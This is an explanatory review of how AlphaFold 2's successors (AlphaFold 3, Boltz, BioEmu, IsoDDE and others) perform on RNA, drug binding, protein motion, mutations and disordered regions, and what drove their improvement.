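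The 2024 blind test, CASP16, was much less encouraging. It had 42 RNA targets, and almost all the predictions were poor unless a related structure was available as a template. The best deep-learning methods did no better than traditional ones, and there was no apparent improvement over 2022. AlphaFold 3 scored below the best group, Vfold, which combined deep learning with a traditional method.

The models had learned the most regular part of RNA structure. RNA folds back on itself, and its bases mostly pair according to the standard Watson–Crick rules, which produce double helices. The best predictions captured most of these pairs. Irregular pairs also help hold the molecule in shape, but the predictions reproduced them very poorly. For one target, experimenters had found six irregular pairs, but the closest prediction contained none of them and added one that does not exist.

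Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main cause is probably the much smaller number of RNA structures in the PDB, although RNA may also be inherently harder to predict. Their view fits the doubts that Bouatta and colleagues expressed about RNA in 2021. It also fits a later benchmark by Bernard and colleagues, in which AlphaFold 3 generalised well to ribosomal RNA, which accounts for most of the long RNA structures in the PDB, but had difficulty with RNA families that have no known relatives.

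In 2026, CASP's organisers rejected claims that deep learning had solved the problem, noting that a later public contest on the data-science site Kaggle had confirmed the CASP16 findings. AlphaFold 2 could not accept RNA as input, and it took about three years for a successor to do so. Six years after AlphaFold 2, the shortage of known RNA structures still limits what its successors can predict.

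### Where a drug binds

Researchers usually test a ligand prediction by laying the predicted binding pocket over the real one and calculating the root-mean-square distance between the ligand's predicted and true atom positions. The prediction counts as successful if that distance is below 2 ångströms, less than one and a half times the width of a carbon atom. A prediction can meet this standard and still get individual contacts wrong.

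PoseBusters is a widely used benchmark of 428 protein–ligand structures that entered the PDB in 2021 or later. Abramson and colleagues trained a separate version of AlphaFold 3 on structures released by September 2019 to keep the benchmark structures out of its training data.

The in-development model of 2023 succeeded on 73.6 per cent of the PoseBusters benchmark. AutoDock Vina, a standard docking program, succeeded on 52.3 per cent, even though it was given the real protein structure with the pocket already in the right shape. Vina's success rate fell to 13.1 per cent when DeepMind gave it structures predicted by AlphaFold 2.3 instead, which shows that a good overall protein structure helps little if the pocket is slightly wrong.

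The published version of AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 76 per cent of its predictions and Chai-1 in 77 per cent, according to EMBL-EBI. Chai-1's rate rose to 81 per cent when users supplied the protein's structure without the ligand. Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 was far more accurate than RoseTTAFold All-Atom. The limitation had therefore eased substantially about three years after AlphaFold 2, but roughly a quarter of predictions still failed. Sugars attached to proteins were harder to predict, and AlphaFold 3 placed only 42 to 46 per cent of them within 2 ångströms.

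CASP16 tested the models on 228 complexes of four proteins, all from drug companies' own data. The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 as a control, and it comfortably beat every participating group. But the organisers describe the test as relatively easy, because the proteins are well-known drug targets and the PDB already contained some of their complexes with ligands.

AlphaFold 3 is less reliable when a drug changes the protein's shape. Cereblon, part of the machinery that marks proteins for destruction, is open on its own and closes around certain drugs, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form with or without the drug. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, AlphaFold 3 did best on proteins that move by less than 0.5 ångströms when a ligand binds. It also tended to show G protein-coupled receptors, a large family of drug targets, in their active form, even when the ligand blocks activation.

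### Unfamiliar drugs and altered binding sites

The PoseBusters results do not show how well the models handle unfamiliar drugs. Every structure in the test was newer than the training data, but many may have resembled older ones, because the benchmark does not filter out similar proteins. In 2025, Škrinjar and colleagues introduced Runs N' Poses, which sorts protein–ligand complexes by similarity to the training data to test how well models handle new pockets and ligands.

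Isomorphic Labs, which co-developed AlphaFold 3, accepts that such benchmarks show the model can struggle with structures unlike its training examples. It says that many of the biggest opportunities in drug discovery involve such structures. It claims that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar group of complexes in Runs N' Poses.

On FoldBench, AlphaFold 3 became less accurate as ligands became less like those in the training data. Dividing cases into familiar and unfamiliar at a single cut-off can hide this decline. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 64.9 per cent of ligand cases overall, 69.0 per cent of those with unfamiliar proteins and 64.3 per cent of those with unfamiliar ligands. FoldBench counts a protein as unfamiliar if less than 40 per cent of its sequence matches any training protein, but even such a protein can have a familiar fold and pocket.

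Masters and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold 3 responds to the physics of a binding site. They changed the site's amino acids so that the usual ligand could no longer bind there, then gave the program the altered protein. It still put molecules such as haem and ATP, the cell's energy carrier, in their usual places. The researchers concluded that it relies on patterns in the rest of the protein, or in its overall fold, instead of the interactions between the ligand and the site.

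These altered proteins were unlike anything in the PDB, and a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, so it might rely on such patterns when the input is strange and still predict ordinary drugs well. But tumours and viruses in patients develop mutations that stop a drug from binding. If a model places the drug in the pocket regardless, chemists cannot rely on it to identify such mutations.

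Other evidence suggests that AlphaFold 3 has learned some chemistry. Shamir and London tested whether it could distinguish drugs that form a chemical bond with their target from decoys with similar properties. AlphaFold 3 ranked a randomly chosen true binder above a randomly chosen decoy about 98 per cent of the time, far more often than traditional programs did. It also placed one ligand within 0.45 ångströms of its experimentally determined position, in a complex solved after the model's training data ended. Some of the other binders may have resembled training examples, so it is unclear how far this ability extends to new chemistry.

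If IsoDDE's results hold up, they would be the strongest sign that a successor can overcome this weakness. In one published example, IsoDDE correctly placed a drug in a pocket that is hidden until the drug binds, while AlphaFold 3 failed to do so. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who develops open versions of AlphaFold, called the system "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4". He was especially impressed by its results on unfamiliar molecules, but added that outsiders know nothing about the details.

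One unknown is how much the results depend on private data. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that Isomorphic Labs had tried hard to gain access to drug companies' unpublished structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his own team is still making gains with public data. Max Jaderberg, the president of Isomorphic Labs, attributes the results to computing power, data and algorithms.

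Private structures do seem to help another model, OpenFold3. A consortium of drug companies trained this open-source counterpart of AlphaFold 3 on more than 20,000 proprietary structures. According to IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, which summarises a report in Nature, OpenFold3 performed much better than models trained on public data. This suggests that a shortage of data is one reason public models do badly on unfamiliar drugs, though it does not settle how IsoDDE achieved its results.

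### How strongly a drug binds

A chemist choosing between two drugs that fit the same pocket needs to know their binding affinities. The most accurate established approach is a physical simulation called free energy perturbation, which gradually transforms one drug into the other inside the pocket and calculates how the binding energy changes. These simulations take a lot of computing time, so a faster neural network that matched their accuracy would be very useful.

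Better structures alone are not enough to predict how strongly proteins bind other molecules. In CASP16, participants predicted these affinities, then tried again with the experimental structures. Gilson, Eberhardt and Škrinjar, who helped to assess the results, found that the structures did not improve the predictions. They suggest that the formulas used to convert a structure into a binding strength are a key limit. Overall accuracy was similar to that in D3R, an earlier series of blind challenges.

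Work on HelixFold-3, a Chinese counterpart of AlphaFold 3, supports this explanation. Furui and Ohue used its predicted structures as starting points for simulations that estimated free energy, and the estimates were about as accurate as those from crystal structures.

Boltz-2 began to predict binding affinity directly in 2025, about five years after AlphaFold 2. Isomorphic Labs says deep-learning methods still lagged behind physical simulation until its own system, IsoDDE, which it says outperforms both on public benchmarks. The company has a commercial interest in that comparison. One of the benchmarks was the affinity task from CASP16, but the company reported its results more than a year after the contest, and the test was not blind.

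Corso called IsoDDE's results "a new baseline to match — but also to pass". Outsiders can test Boltz-2's affinity predictions on new compounds because the model is open, but they cannot test IsoDDE's.

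## Can its successors predict motion, mutation effects and proteins without relatives?

AlphaFold 2's successors have made more progress on binding than on motion, mutations, disordered regions and proteins with few relatives. Newer models can find many of the shapes a protein takes and estimate how much a mutation weakens it. But all of these limitations remain, and for some, biologists lack the measurements to check predictions.

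### Why one sequence gives one shape

A protein crystal forms when vast numbers of copies pack together in nearly the same shape, so a crystal structure usually records only that shape, and at a very low temperature. The protein-modelling researcher couteiral points out in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that most of what biologists know about proteins comes from samples at about −200 °C.

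If a protein takes two shapes and the PDB holds only one, the other was not in AlphaFold 2's training data. If the PDB holds both, the same sequence has two right answers, and a program that gives only one answer will usually do best by giving the more common one.

AlphaFold 3 was trained on the same archive. According to EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, users can get more varied predictions by running it repeatedly or changing the alignment, but this isn't guaranteed to find another real shape.

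### Thinning out the alignment

Changing the alignment sometimes works because a protein's relatives can carry traces of both shapes. In a full alignment, the paired mutations that reflect the main shape tend to mask the rest. Removing most of the sequences weakens that signal, and the network may then predict the other shape. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* warns that the resulting structure may be less accurate.

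Two later methods are more selective. SPEACH_AF overwrites chosen columns of the alignment with alanine, a small amino acid, which hides the paired mutations there. In its developers' tests on 16 proteins, it found alternative shapes for almost all of them, but none of the 16 was a fold switcher. AF-cluster groups closely related sequences and runs AlphaFold 2 on each group, in case one branch of the family has a stronger trace of the second shape.

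Proteins that switch folds proved much harder to predict. In 2024, *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* reported tests on 92 of them. SPEACH_AF found both folds of seven proteins, AF-cluster of 18, and AlphaFold 3 of only seven, although the researchers supplied as many of the proteins' binding partners as its server allowed. All the methods together found both folds of 32 proteins, or 35 per cent.

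The alignments often contained the missing information. A separate statistical method had detected traces of both folds in the alignments of 56 of the proteins, but AlphaFold 2 missed one of the folds for 35 of them.

A biologist who did not already know the second fold would also have had trouble recognising it. About 30 per cent of AF-cluster's structures matched neither known fold, as did nearly 70 per cent of its most confident predictions.

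### Were the successes memorised?

Because AlphaFold 2 had probably seen both folds of all 92 proteins in training, the researchers also tested seven proteins whose alternative folds were not in the training data. They counted one success, on the protein most similar to a fold switcher that AlphaFold had probably seen.

They then looked for direct signs of memorisation in RfaH, a bacterial protein with one end that switches between a bundle of helices and a flatter arrangement called a β-sheet. AlphaFold 2 predicted the sheet on its first pass, when the alignment is the main guide to the shape. On later passes, which reuse the program's own output, it predicted helices instead. The program draws a fresh sample of the alignment on each pass, but this did not explain the change, because every sample gave a sheet when the researchers used it for a single pass.

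Finally, they gave the program that end of the protein alone, with no related sequences. All 25 predictions were helical, although in experiments the isolated fragment folds into a sheet. The helices most likely came from a structure that the network stored during training. Similar runs on a few other proteins, including KaiB, also reproduced known structures without an alignment. This is strong evidence that AlphaFold 2 memorised some of its correct answers, but does not show that it memorised most of them.

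Schafer and Porter (2024), two members of the team, tested the explanation another way in *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*. They ran CFold, a version of the AlphaFold 2 network trained on fewer structures, on eight fold switchers. They concluded that AlphaFold 2 owed its successes to its training set. The title of the later journal version, *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, limits the claim to some conformations.

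Other researchers argue that AlphaFold 2 combines evolutionary clues with learned information about which shapes are stable. Its success with artificial proteins supports this view, because newly designed proteins have no evolutionary history. Another method, AFSample2, also found a fold that the 2024 tests had missed, the second fold of Sa1, an engineered protein outside the training data. The researchers who argue for memorisation consider this consistent with their own results, and had already noted that the training data contained a related three-helix bundle. Both explanations could be partly right, but neither gives biologists much reason to rely on AlphaFold to discover new fold-switching proteins.

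### BioEmu's approach to motion

Microsoft's BioEmu generates thousands of structures for a protein and is designed to produce each shape as often as it occurs in reality. *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. AlphaFold 2's Evoformer first processes the sequence and its alignment. A diffusion model then turns random positions into a protein backbone in 30 to 50 steps, and each new random start gives another sample.

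Lewis and colleagues trained BioEmu in three stages:

- They started with AlphaFold's predicted structures, grouped so that the network learned to link one sequence with several shapes.
- They added more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, which simulates the forces on a protein's atoms and moves them in tiny steps. One millisecond takes about a trillion steps.
- They used about 500,000 laboratory measurements of stability. BioEmu generated rough samples of each protein, and the researchers adjusted the network until the share of folded samples matched the measurement.

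They used free energy to judge the proportions. If a protein spends a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of its time in shape A and *p*<sub>B</sub> in shape B, the free-energy difference between them is −*kT* ln(*p*<sub>A</sub>/*p*<sub>B</sub>), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) in this difference makes the ratio *p*<sub>A</sub>/*p*<sub>B</sub> wrong by a factor of about five.

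In a preliminary test on 12 small, fast-folding proteins, the researchers trained a separate version of the model for each protein on simulations of the other 11. The average error against the simulations was 0.74 kcal/mol. The main model's error was 0.9 kcal/mol on protein domains excluded from its training. Results from two standard simulation methods can differ by about as much.

BioEmu took at most about an hour on one graphics processor to generate 10,000 samples of a fast-folding protein. The simulations had needed from 2,000 to more than 100,000 processor-hours, which made BioEmu 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. This comparison leaves out the computing time for the simulations used to train BioEmu, but the developers run those only once and can then apply the model to many proteins.

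For a set of proteins whose domains move, BioEmu also reproduced 83 per cent of the known structures to within 3 ångströms. A structure counted as reproduced if at least 0.1 per cent of the samples were that close, so this result is only weak evidence that BioEmu predicts the proportions of each structure correctly. A version trained without AlphaFold 2's stored representations, and without proteins similar to the test cases, did about as well. Simple memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the result, at least for the movements tested. These were mostly shifting domains, local unfolding and hidden pockets, which are less drastic than a change of fold.

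### Where BioEmu fails

*Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that BioEmu is better at showing where a protein moves than how much time it spends in each shape. The study compared BioEmu with short simulations of 50 proteins. For 39 of them, BioEmu's pattern of flexible and rigid regions agreed well with the simulation.

They also tested ten proteins that change shape when they bind a ligand. BioEmu found both shapes for nine of them, but its samples favoured the bound shape, even though the unbound shape should be more stable when no ligand is present. Lewis and colleagues had seen a similar bias in proteins with hidden pockets, where BioEmu found 86 per cent of the bound shapes but only 56 per cent of the unbound ones. Later stages of training did not correct the bias, which Zha and colleagues trace to the first stage,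 because AlphaFold's predicted structures also favour the bound shape.

BioEmu's dependence on AlphaFold also means that its ensemble can be wrong if the starting structure is wrong. *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) notes this problem for pro-IL-18, an immune-system protein. BioEmu gives no confidence score to warn the user.

The original BioEmu handles only single chains at one temperature, without ligands or membranes, and its samples have no order in time. *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, November 2026) removed several of these restrictions. It accepts complexes, DNA, RNA and ligands, and can predict what a structure will look like after a chosen interval.

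In one test, BioEmu2 ran 50 simulations of adenylate kinase, an enzyme that closes around its ligands. With the ligands present, the enzyme closed within 50 simulated microseconds in about 40 per cent of runs. Without them, it never closed, so BioEmu2 avoided the kind of mistake that AlphaFold 3 makes with cereblon.

BioEmu2's free-energy errors were 0.7 to 1.2 kcal/mol, but for proteins and protein complexes it sampled only about half the states the simulations reached. The original BioEmu still did better on single proteins, probably because the developers have not yet trained BioEmu2 on stability measurements. They do not claim that it accurately predicts the speed of slow changes.

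Most of these scores measure agreement with simulations, which are only approximate. Couteiral thinks the field has made no real progress on ensembles "at all", partly because it lacks good reference data. That seems too harsh about finding new shapes, given BioEmu's results on experimentally solved structures. It is fairer about the proportions of each shape, which few experiments have measured.

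### What a mutation does

A mutation can change a protein's folded shape, make the protein less stable or cause disease, and predicting each of these is a separate problem. For example, a mutation can cause disease without changing the protein's shape or stability, by damaging the site where another molecule binds.

The models have improved most at predicting stability. BioEmu's developers trained it on 502,442 mutant sequences from MEGAscale, a large and uniform set of stability measurements. Pak and colleagues could find far fewer measurements in 2023.

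BioEmu predicted how mutations changed the stability of 95 test proteins with an average error below 0.8 kcal/mol and a rank correlation with measurements above 0.6. Its predictions matched measurements much more closely than AlphaFold 2's confidence score did in Pak and colleagues' study, though the two studies tested different mutations. BioEmu's error rose to about 1 kcal/mol on proteins less similar to those in its training data, which covered mutants of only 361 original proteins.

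BioEmu can also suggest why a mutation makes a protein less stable. In one designed protein, a mutation puts proline, which tends to disrupt helices, into the first helix. BioEmu predicted that the protein would lose 1.8 kcal/mol of stability, close to the measured 2.1, and the helix unfolded in its sampled structures.

BioEmu is much less useful when a mutation shifts a protein from one folded shape to another. Zha and colleagues compared mutations that drive cancer with harmless ones in three proteins. They expected the harmful ones to change the range of shapes more, but BioEmu's samples did not separate the two groups. Three proteins make a small test, and some cancer mutations may act without changing the protein's shape. But Zha and colleagues plausibly suggest that BioEmu failed because its training on mutants concentrated on whether a protein folds or unfolds.

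AlphaFold 3 can miss the effect of even large differences in sequence. The human proteins BCCIPα and BCCIPβ are 80 per cent identical, but experiments show that they fold differently. The memorisation researchers found that both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 predicted BCCIPβ's fold for BCCIPα, even when given BCCIPα's binding partner.

DeepMind's AlphaMissense, released in 2023, predicts whether a mutation is likely to cause disease, but not how it changes the protein's structure or stability. It adapts AlphaFold's network to score, from 0 to 1, how likely a change of one amino acid is to be harmful. In training, its developers treated variants that are common in humans and other primates as probably harmless, and contrasted them with variants that nobody had observed. A geneticist can use the score to decide which of a patient's variants to investigate first, but a chemist who wants to repair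 the protein still has to find out what the mutation did to it.

### Proteins without relatives

Meta's ESMFold, released in 2022, predicts a protein's structure without an alignment. Its developers first trained a language model on millions of protein sequences by hiding some of the amino acids and making the model fill them in. To do this well, the model has to learn which amino acids tend to occur together, and those patterns partly reflect which ones touch in the folded protein. A second network turns what the language model has computed into a structure.

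ESMFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence alone, without the slow search for related proteins. It is less accurate on average than AlphaFold 2 with a good alignment of related sequences, especially on difficult proteins.

Critics argue that protein language models still depend on the same evolutionary information as AlphaFold 2. A language model trained on thousands of related sequences can store in its weights the paired mutations that AlphaFold 2 finds in an alignment. If so, proteins with few known relatives are a problem for both, because the language model had few similar sequences to learn from. *Fold-switching proteins* reports that ESMFold, like AlphaFold, has difficulty with proteins that switch folds and does not consistently capture both folds.

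Newer models have not clearly solved the problem of proteins without close relatives either. EMBL-EBI still lists these proteins among AlphaFold 3's difficult cases and suggests generating many predictions and ranking them. BioEmu2 also uses alignments.

AlphaFold 3 showed a hint of improvement in the 2024 CASP contest, beating a server running AlphaFold 2 by more than ten points on seven single-protein targets. Three were viral proteins, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 3 may depend less on a good alignment. Accuracy varied little with alignment depth across the contest, but very few targets had shallow alignments, so CASP barely tested that dependence.

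Some proteins without relatives are easy to predict. Designers usually choose tidy, stable folds for artificial proteins, and couteiral thinks this leaves AlphaFold with far fewer plausible shapes to consider. A natural protein with an irregular structure and no known family is a harder test.

### What counts as correct for a disordered region

The correct prediction for a disordered region is a conformational ensemble, the set of shapes it moves between, but experiments mostly measure averages over those shapes, such as the protein's overall size. Many different ensembles can have the same average, so matching the measured size is necessary but doesn't show that a model has predicted the right shapes.

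BioEmu predicts the size of disordered proteins fairly well. Its predictions correlated well with measurements, even though Lewis and colleagues had not trained it specifically on such proteins. They also tested it on complexin II, a disordered protein that helps nerve cells release their signals, and it produced a flexible chain with the short helices that experimenters had already found.

In one of two comparison simulations of complexin II, the protein collapsed into a rigid ball, and in the other, its known helices became unstable. The simulations were probably too short to be reliable, but their disagreement shows how hard it is to find a reference for disordered proteins like this one. *AI-based Methods for Simulating, Sampling, and Predicting Protein Ensembles* (2025) reports that models built for disordered proteins often learn from simplified simulations because there is so little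 experimental data.

AlphaFold 3 sometimes draws false helices in disordered regions, but these errors are rare and usually come with a very low confidence score.

CASP first tried to assess ensembles in 2022. *New prediction categories in CASP15* defines them to include both disordered proteins and proteins that change shape when their surroundings change. In 2024, two of the contest's 101 targets were ensembles for which experimenters had only averaged measurements, not atomic coordinates. For targets with several known structures, the organisers compared every submitted model with every known shape, and the assessors combined the scores.

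The 2024 results were generally poor when no related structure was available as a template, and predictions of alternative shapes were usually not very accurate in detail. Kryshtafovych and colleagues caution that the small number of targets limits the conclusions. There is also no settled way to score these predictions. A model rewarded only for finding known shapes can score well by predicting too much flexibility for every protein.

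### Verdicts

The table separates the questions about motion and mutations because the answers differ.

| Limitation | Verdict | What a successor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a protein's other shapes | Eased | Predict fold switches that are absent from the training data |
| Time spent in each shape | Eased for small proteins | Stop favouring shapes that need a ligand |
| Mutations: change in stability | Eased | Stay accurate on unfamiliar protein families |
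| Mutations: change in folded shape | Standing | Predict shifts between folded shapes |
| Mutations: risk of disease | Eased | Explain how the mutation causes harm |
| Proteins with few known relatives | Standing | Match AlphaFold 2's usual accuracy on irregular natural proteins |
| Disordered regions | Eased for overall size | Match several independent measurements of the same ensemble |

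## What made the successors better?

AlphaFold's successors were better mainly because people redesigned the networks, chose the training data and borrowed ideas from other parts of AI. The one direct contribution from AI systems was that several of the models learned partly from structures earlier models had predicted. Training on these predictions improved accuracy, but humans planned it and it added no new measurements.

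### Design and data in AlphaFold 2

In an ablation, researchers remove a component, retrain the model and measure the loss in accuracy to estimate what the component contributed. Jumper and colleagues did this for AlphaFold 2 and found that many components helped. *Starting at Go* interprets their results as separate contributions that largely add up to the total.

Adding up the effects of removing individual components can mislead when one component can compensate for the loss of another. AlphaFold 2 has two ways to keep its pair table geometrically consistent. One uses attention, and the other, which takes less compute, combines two sides of a triangle to update the third. Jumper and colleagues found that a network with either one could produce highly accurate structures, though both together worked better. An ablation that removes only one therefore underestimates how much the model depends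 on geometric consistency. Similarly, each of the two large sequence databases could largely make up for the loss of the other.

Retraining the same design on less data gives a cleaner comparison. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 with open training code and trained it on random samples of the PDB. Its accuracy score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the predicted distances between nearby amino acids match the real structure. With all the data, the model peaked at 0.83. With 10,000 protein chains, or 7.6 per cent of the data, it passed 0.81 after a much shorter training run. With only 1,000 chains, it reached 0.64. The first AlphaFold, which learned from more than 100,000 chains, had a median of 0.62 at CASP in 2018.

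The last two figures come from different test proteins, so they are only roughly comparable. But if the new design could match the old one with about a hundredth of the structures, a larger archive cannot explain much of the improvement. The small models still used full sequence alignments, so this result does not show that AlphaFold 2 could work without evolutionary data. Ahdritz and colleagues also warn that models trained so briefly do not learn the rarer elements of protein structure.

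The variety of the training structures mattered as well as their number. A model trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the known fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random. This may help explain the poor results on RNA. Ahdritz and colleagues counted only 1,664 RNA structures in the PDB, and most of the long ones are ribosomal.

### The changes in AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1

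It is harder to tell how much of AlphaFold 3's improvement came from its design and how much from its data, because its developers changed both at once. The new data came largely from the same archive. Lindsay Willmore, a DeepMind engineer, says the team decided to train on everything in the dataset that had worked so well for proteins (Gartenberg, 2024, *How we built AlphaFold 3 to predict the structure and interaction*). The new design made this possible by treating every molecule as a set of atoms.

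The developers also had to manage the training closely. Abramson and colleagues noticed that while some of the model's abilities were still improving, others had peaked early and then declined, most likely because the model was overfitting to a small number of examples. They adjusted how often they sampled each dataset and used a weighted average of many scores to decide which version of the model to keep.

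Some ideas came from other kinds of AI. AlphaFold 3's diffusion module resembles those in image generators. AlphaFold 2's developers hid parts of the alignment and made the network fill them in, a technique from language models. Boltz-1's developers built its confidence model by fine-tuning a copy of the trained network, an approach based on how language-model developers build the models that grade their chatbots' answers. Progress elsewhere in AI therefore helped protein models, but people recognised the useful ideas and adapted them.

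Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, found that only 43 per cent of Boltz-1's top-ranked predictions passed a set of basic physical checks, such as realistic bond lengths and no overlapping atoms. They wrote formulas that penalise each kind of error and used them to steer the diffusion process. This raised the share to 97 per cent, with similar accuracy and no retraining.

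Wohlwend and colleagues could not measure their other changes as well, including a new way to match up the alignments of different chains and a new order for the operations inside each block. Training a full-size model costs too much to repeat for every idea, so they tested the changes on smaller models and assumed that the benefits would carry over.

### What it costs to copy a design

A published design takes much less time to copy than to invent. DeepMind describes the AlphaFold project as four years of work, but the final training run for AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days. The table compares that run with those of later models. Figures for different processors are not directly comparable. For example, an H100 is much faster than the A100 that many earlier projects used.

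| Model | Starting point | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind's own redesign | 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days |
| OpenFold | AlphaFold 2 | About 50,000 GPU hours |
| Boltz-1 | AlphaFold 3 | About a quarter of AlphaFold 3's computing time |
| OpenFold3-preview 2 | AlphaFold 3 | 86,016 H100 hours |
| Boltz-2 | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 | Roughly 33,000 H100 hours (estimate) |

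OpenFold reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in the first 1,500 GPU hours of training, or 3 per cent of the total. Researchers can therefore test a change to the design with a small fraction of the compute needed for a full run.

Carlos Outeiral estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would take about 50,000 A100 GPU-hours, or $80,000 at Amazon's 2026 prices. This covers one successful run but not salaries or failed experiments. The Boltz-2 figure is even rougher. *STORM* (2026) scaled down the cost of training OpenFold3-preview 2 on 13 million structures to Boltz-2's 5 million, assuming that cost is proportional to the number of structures.

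Other teams quickly copied AlphaFold 3. Outeiral names the Chai-1 and Protenix teams as the fastest to do so, though neither released its trained weights at first. He thinks that within a year several models were 90 per cent of the way to AlphaFold 3's performance.

Engineers have also cut training time. *ScaleFold* (2024) found that the Evoformer accounted for 72 per cent of each training step and looked for bottlenecks there. NVIDIA, which makes the processors, reports that an optimised OpenFold trained in 10 hours on 2,080 H100s, compared with seven days for AlphaFold 2's initial training. It also reports that about half as many processors took 12.4 hours, so adding more brought diminishing returns. In protein design, *Emyx* (2026) reports training a model with about a quarter of the GPU hours that the earlier RFdiffusion3 needed.

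The copies were cheap partly because they were trained on AlphaFold 2's predictions. OpenFold's developers needed a large set of predicted structures for training, but training a preliminary model to make them would have cost too much. According to *OpenProteinSet*, they used DeepMind's released AlphaFold 2 instead. Boltz-1 drew half of its examples from OpenFold's set for the first 53,000 of its 68,000 training steps, so nearly 40 per cent of its training examples were structures predicted by AlphaFold 2.

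### How a model learns from predictions

AlphaFold 2's self-distillation is a form of distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. A model that only learned to repeat its own predictions would gain nothing, so Jumper and colleagues gave the final version a harder task than the preliminary one. The preliminary version predicted each structure from the full alignment. The final version had to reproduce that structure from a random part of the alignment and was given only a section of the protein at a time, so it had to get more out of less evidence.

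A model trained on its own predictions can learn its own mistakes. AlphaFold 2's confidence filter removed many of them, and the experimental structures in the training data still gave the final model correct answers to learn from. The developers also ran the process only once, so errors had little chance to build up.

Other developers have set their own filters. OpenFold's developers kept each prediction but ignored any amino acid with a confidence score below 50. *NeoaPred* predicts how protein fragments sit on the immune system's display molecules. Its developers used a much stricter filter, discarding every structure that scored below 92, which left 7,860 of the 48,930 they had predicted.

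These filters are only as reliable as the confidence score. In *NeoaPred*, the score's correlation with true accuracy was 0.72, about the same as in AlphaFold 2. Some wrong predictions with high scores will therefore get through, like those that Terwilliger and colleagues found. The filters also favour proteins that the first model already handled well, so the hardest proteins, where a new model most needs help, supply the fewest examples.

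AlphaFold 3's developers used distillation for a different purpose, to stop the new diffusion module from producing false helices in disordered regions. AlphaFold 2 had shown these regions as long, loose loops. Abramson and colleagues added predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer to the training data, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same, which greatly reduced the false structure. Jonas Adler, one of the developers, told Gartenberg that the team's rule for reading the results was to trust the helices and reject the loose loops.

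In this case, the low-confidence regions were the useful part of AlphaFold 2's output. From them, AlphaFold 3 learned to draw disordered regions as loops that biologists recognise as a warning. It did not learn what shapes those regions take, because AlphaFold 2's loops have no physical meaning. The fault arrived with AlphaFold 3's diffusion module, so distillation mostly restored something AlphaFold 2 could already do.

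None of this adds measurements. A predicted structure depends only on the sequences the model receives and on what the model learned from earlier experiments. Distillation let AlphaFold 2 learn from sequences without known structures, which is probably why it helped so much. But distillation cannot reveal how strongly a drug binds if nobody has measured it, or show a second fold that the first model missed. It can also pass on a bias, which is probably how BioEmu came to favour ligand-bound shapes.

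Distillation is a feedback loop, because a more accurate protein model can make better training data for the next one. But it is a very limited case of recursive self-improvement. AlphaFold 2 could not propose a diffusion module, write training code or detect that AlphaFold 3 was predicting helices that did not exist. Its developers did all of that. Further rounds of distillation would also have drawn only on the same experiments.

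### Has progress slowed since AlphaFold 2?

Outeiral thinks it has, even though investment has grown by orders of magnitude. He describes AlphaFold 2 as a side project at DeepMind, while Isomorphic Labs has raised $600 million and then another $2 billion. He sees only marginal improvement from this investment. He considers AlphaFold 3's predictions much less trustworthy than AlphaFold 2's, and calls IsoDDE "AlphaFold 3.5 in all but name".

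He blames the models' reliance on coevolution, the paired mutations that reveal which amino acids touch. This signal is strongest within a single protein, nearly as strong between proteins that evolved together, much weaker between proteins and DNA, and absent for drugs, which have no evolutionary history. The successors' results broadly fit this pattern. Their predictions for single proteins are close to the limit of experimental accuracy, while those for unfamiliar drugs are still unreliable. He rejects the two usual explanations, a shortage of data and a shortage of computing power. The PDB has grown slowly, from about 140,000 structures in 2018 to 240,000, but he finds it hard to believe that such well-funded companies are short of data. Computing power is not the main obstacle either, if AlphaFold 2 cost only $80,000 to train.

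Outeiral's comparison of funding with results is weaker. Because Isomorphic Labs develops drugs, much of its money pays for work that structure benchmarks don't measure. Outeiral himself says the drug is the only output that ultimately matters in this business.

He is also inconsistent about data. He denies that a shortage of data is the root cause, yet his two remedies are to teach the models physics and to generate new structural and energetic data on an industrial scale. If models need new measurements wherever coevolutionary information runs out, then a shortage of data is a large part of the problem.

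Part of the slowdown is due to a lack of room to improve. *AlphaFold 3 Embraces All Biochemistry* reports that the score for single proteins rose only from 83 to 84 per cent between AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3, while the success rate for pairs of proteins rose by ten points. Predictions of complexes had already improved greatly by 2022, but that improvement relied on the same evolutionary signal, so it does not contradict Outeiral's explanation.

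Antibodies are the best evidence against Outeiral's view, because AlphaFold 3 made large gains on them without the shared evolutionary information he considers essential. Abramson and colleagues conclude that the lack of this information "is not a substantial blocker to progress". Antibody design improved even faster. By Outeiral's account, the first attempt with generative AI failed in 2023, and about two years later four companies reported that roughly 5 to 15 per cent of their designs worked.

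Outeiral replies that AlphaFold 3 has learned roughly which structures are stable, and that this is enough when only a few loops of the antibody can vary. That may be right, but it still means that models can make large gains without coevolution on at least some problems. It also doesn't show how many other problems researchers could narrow down in the same way.

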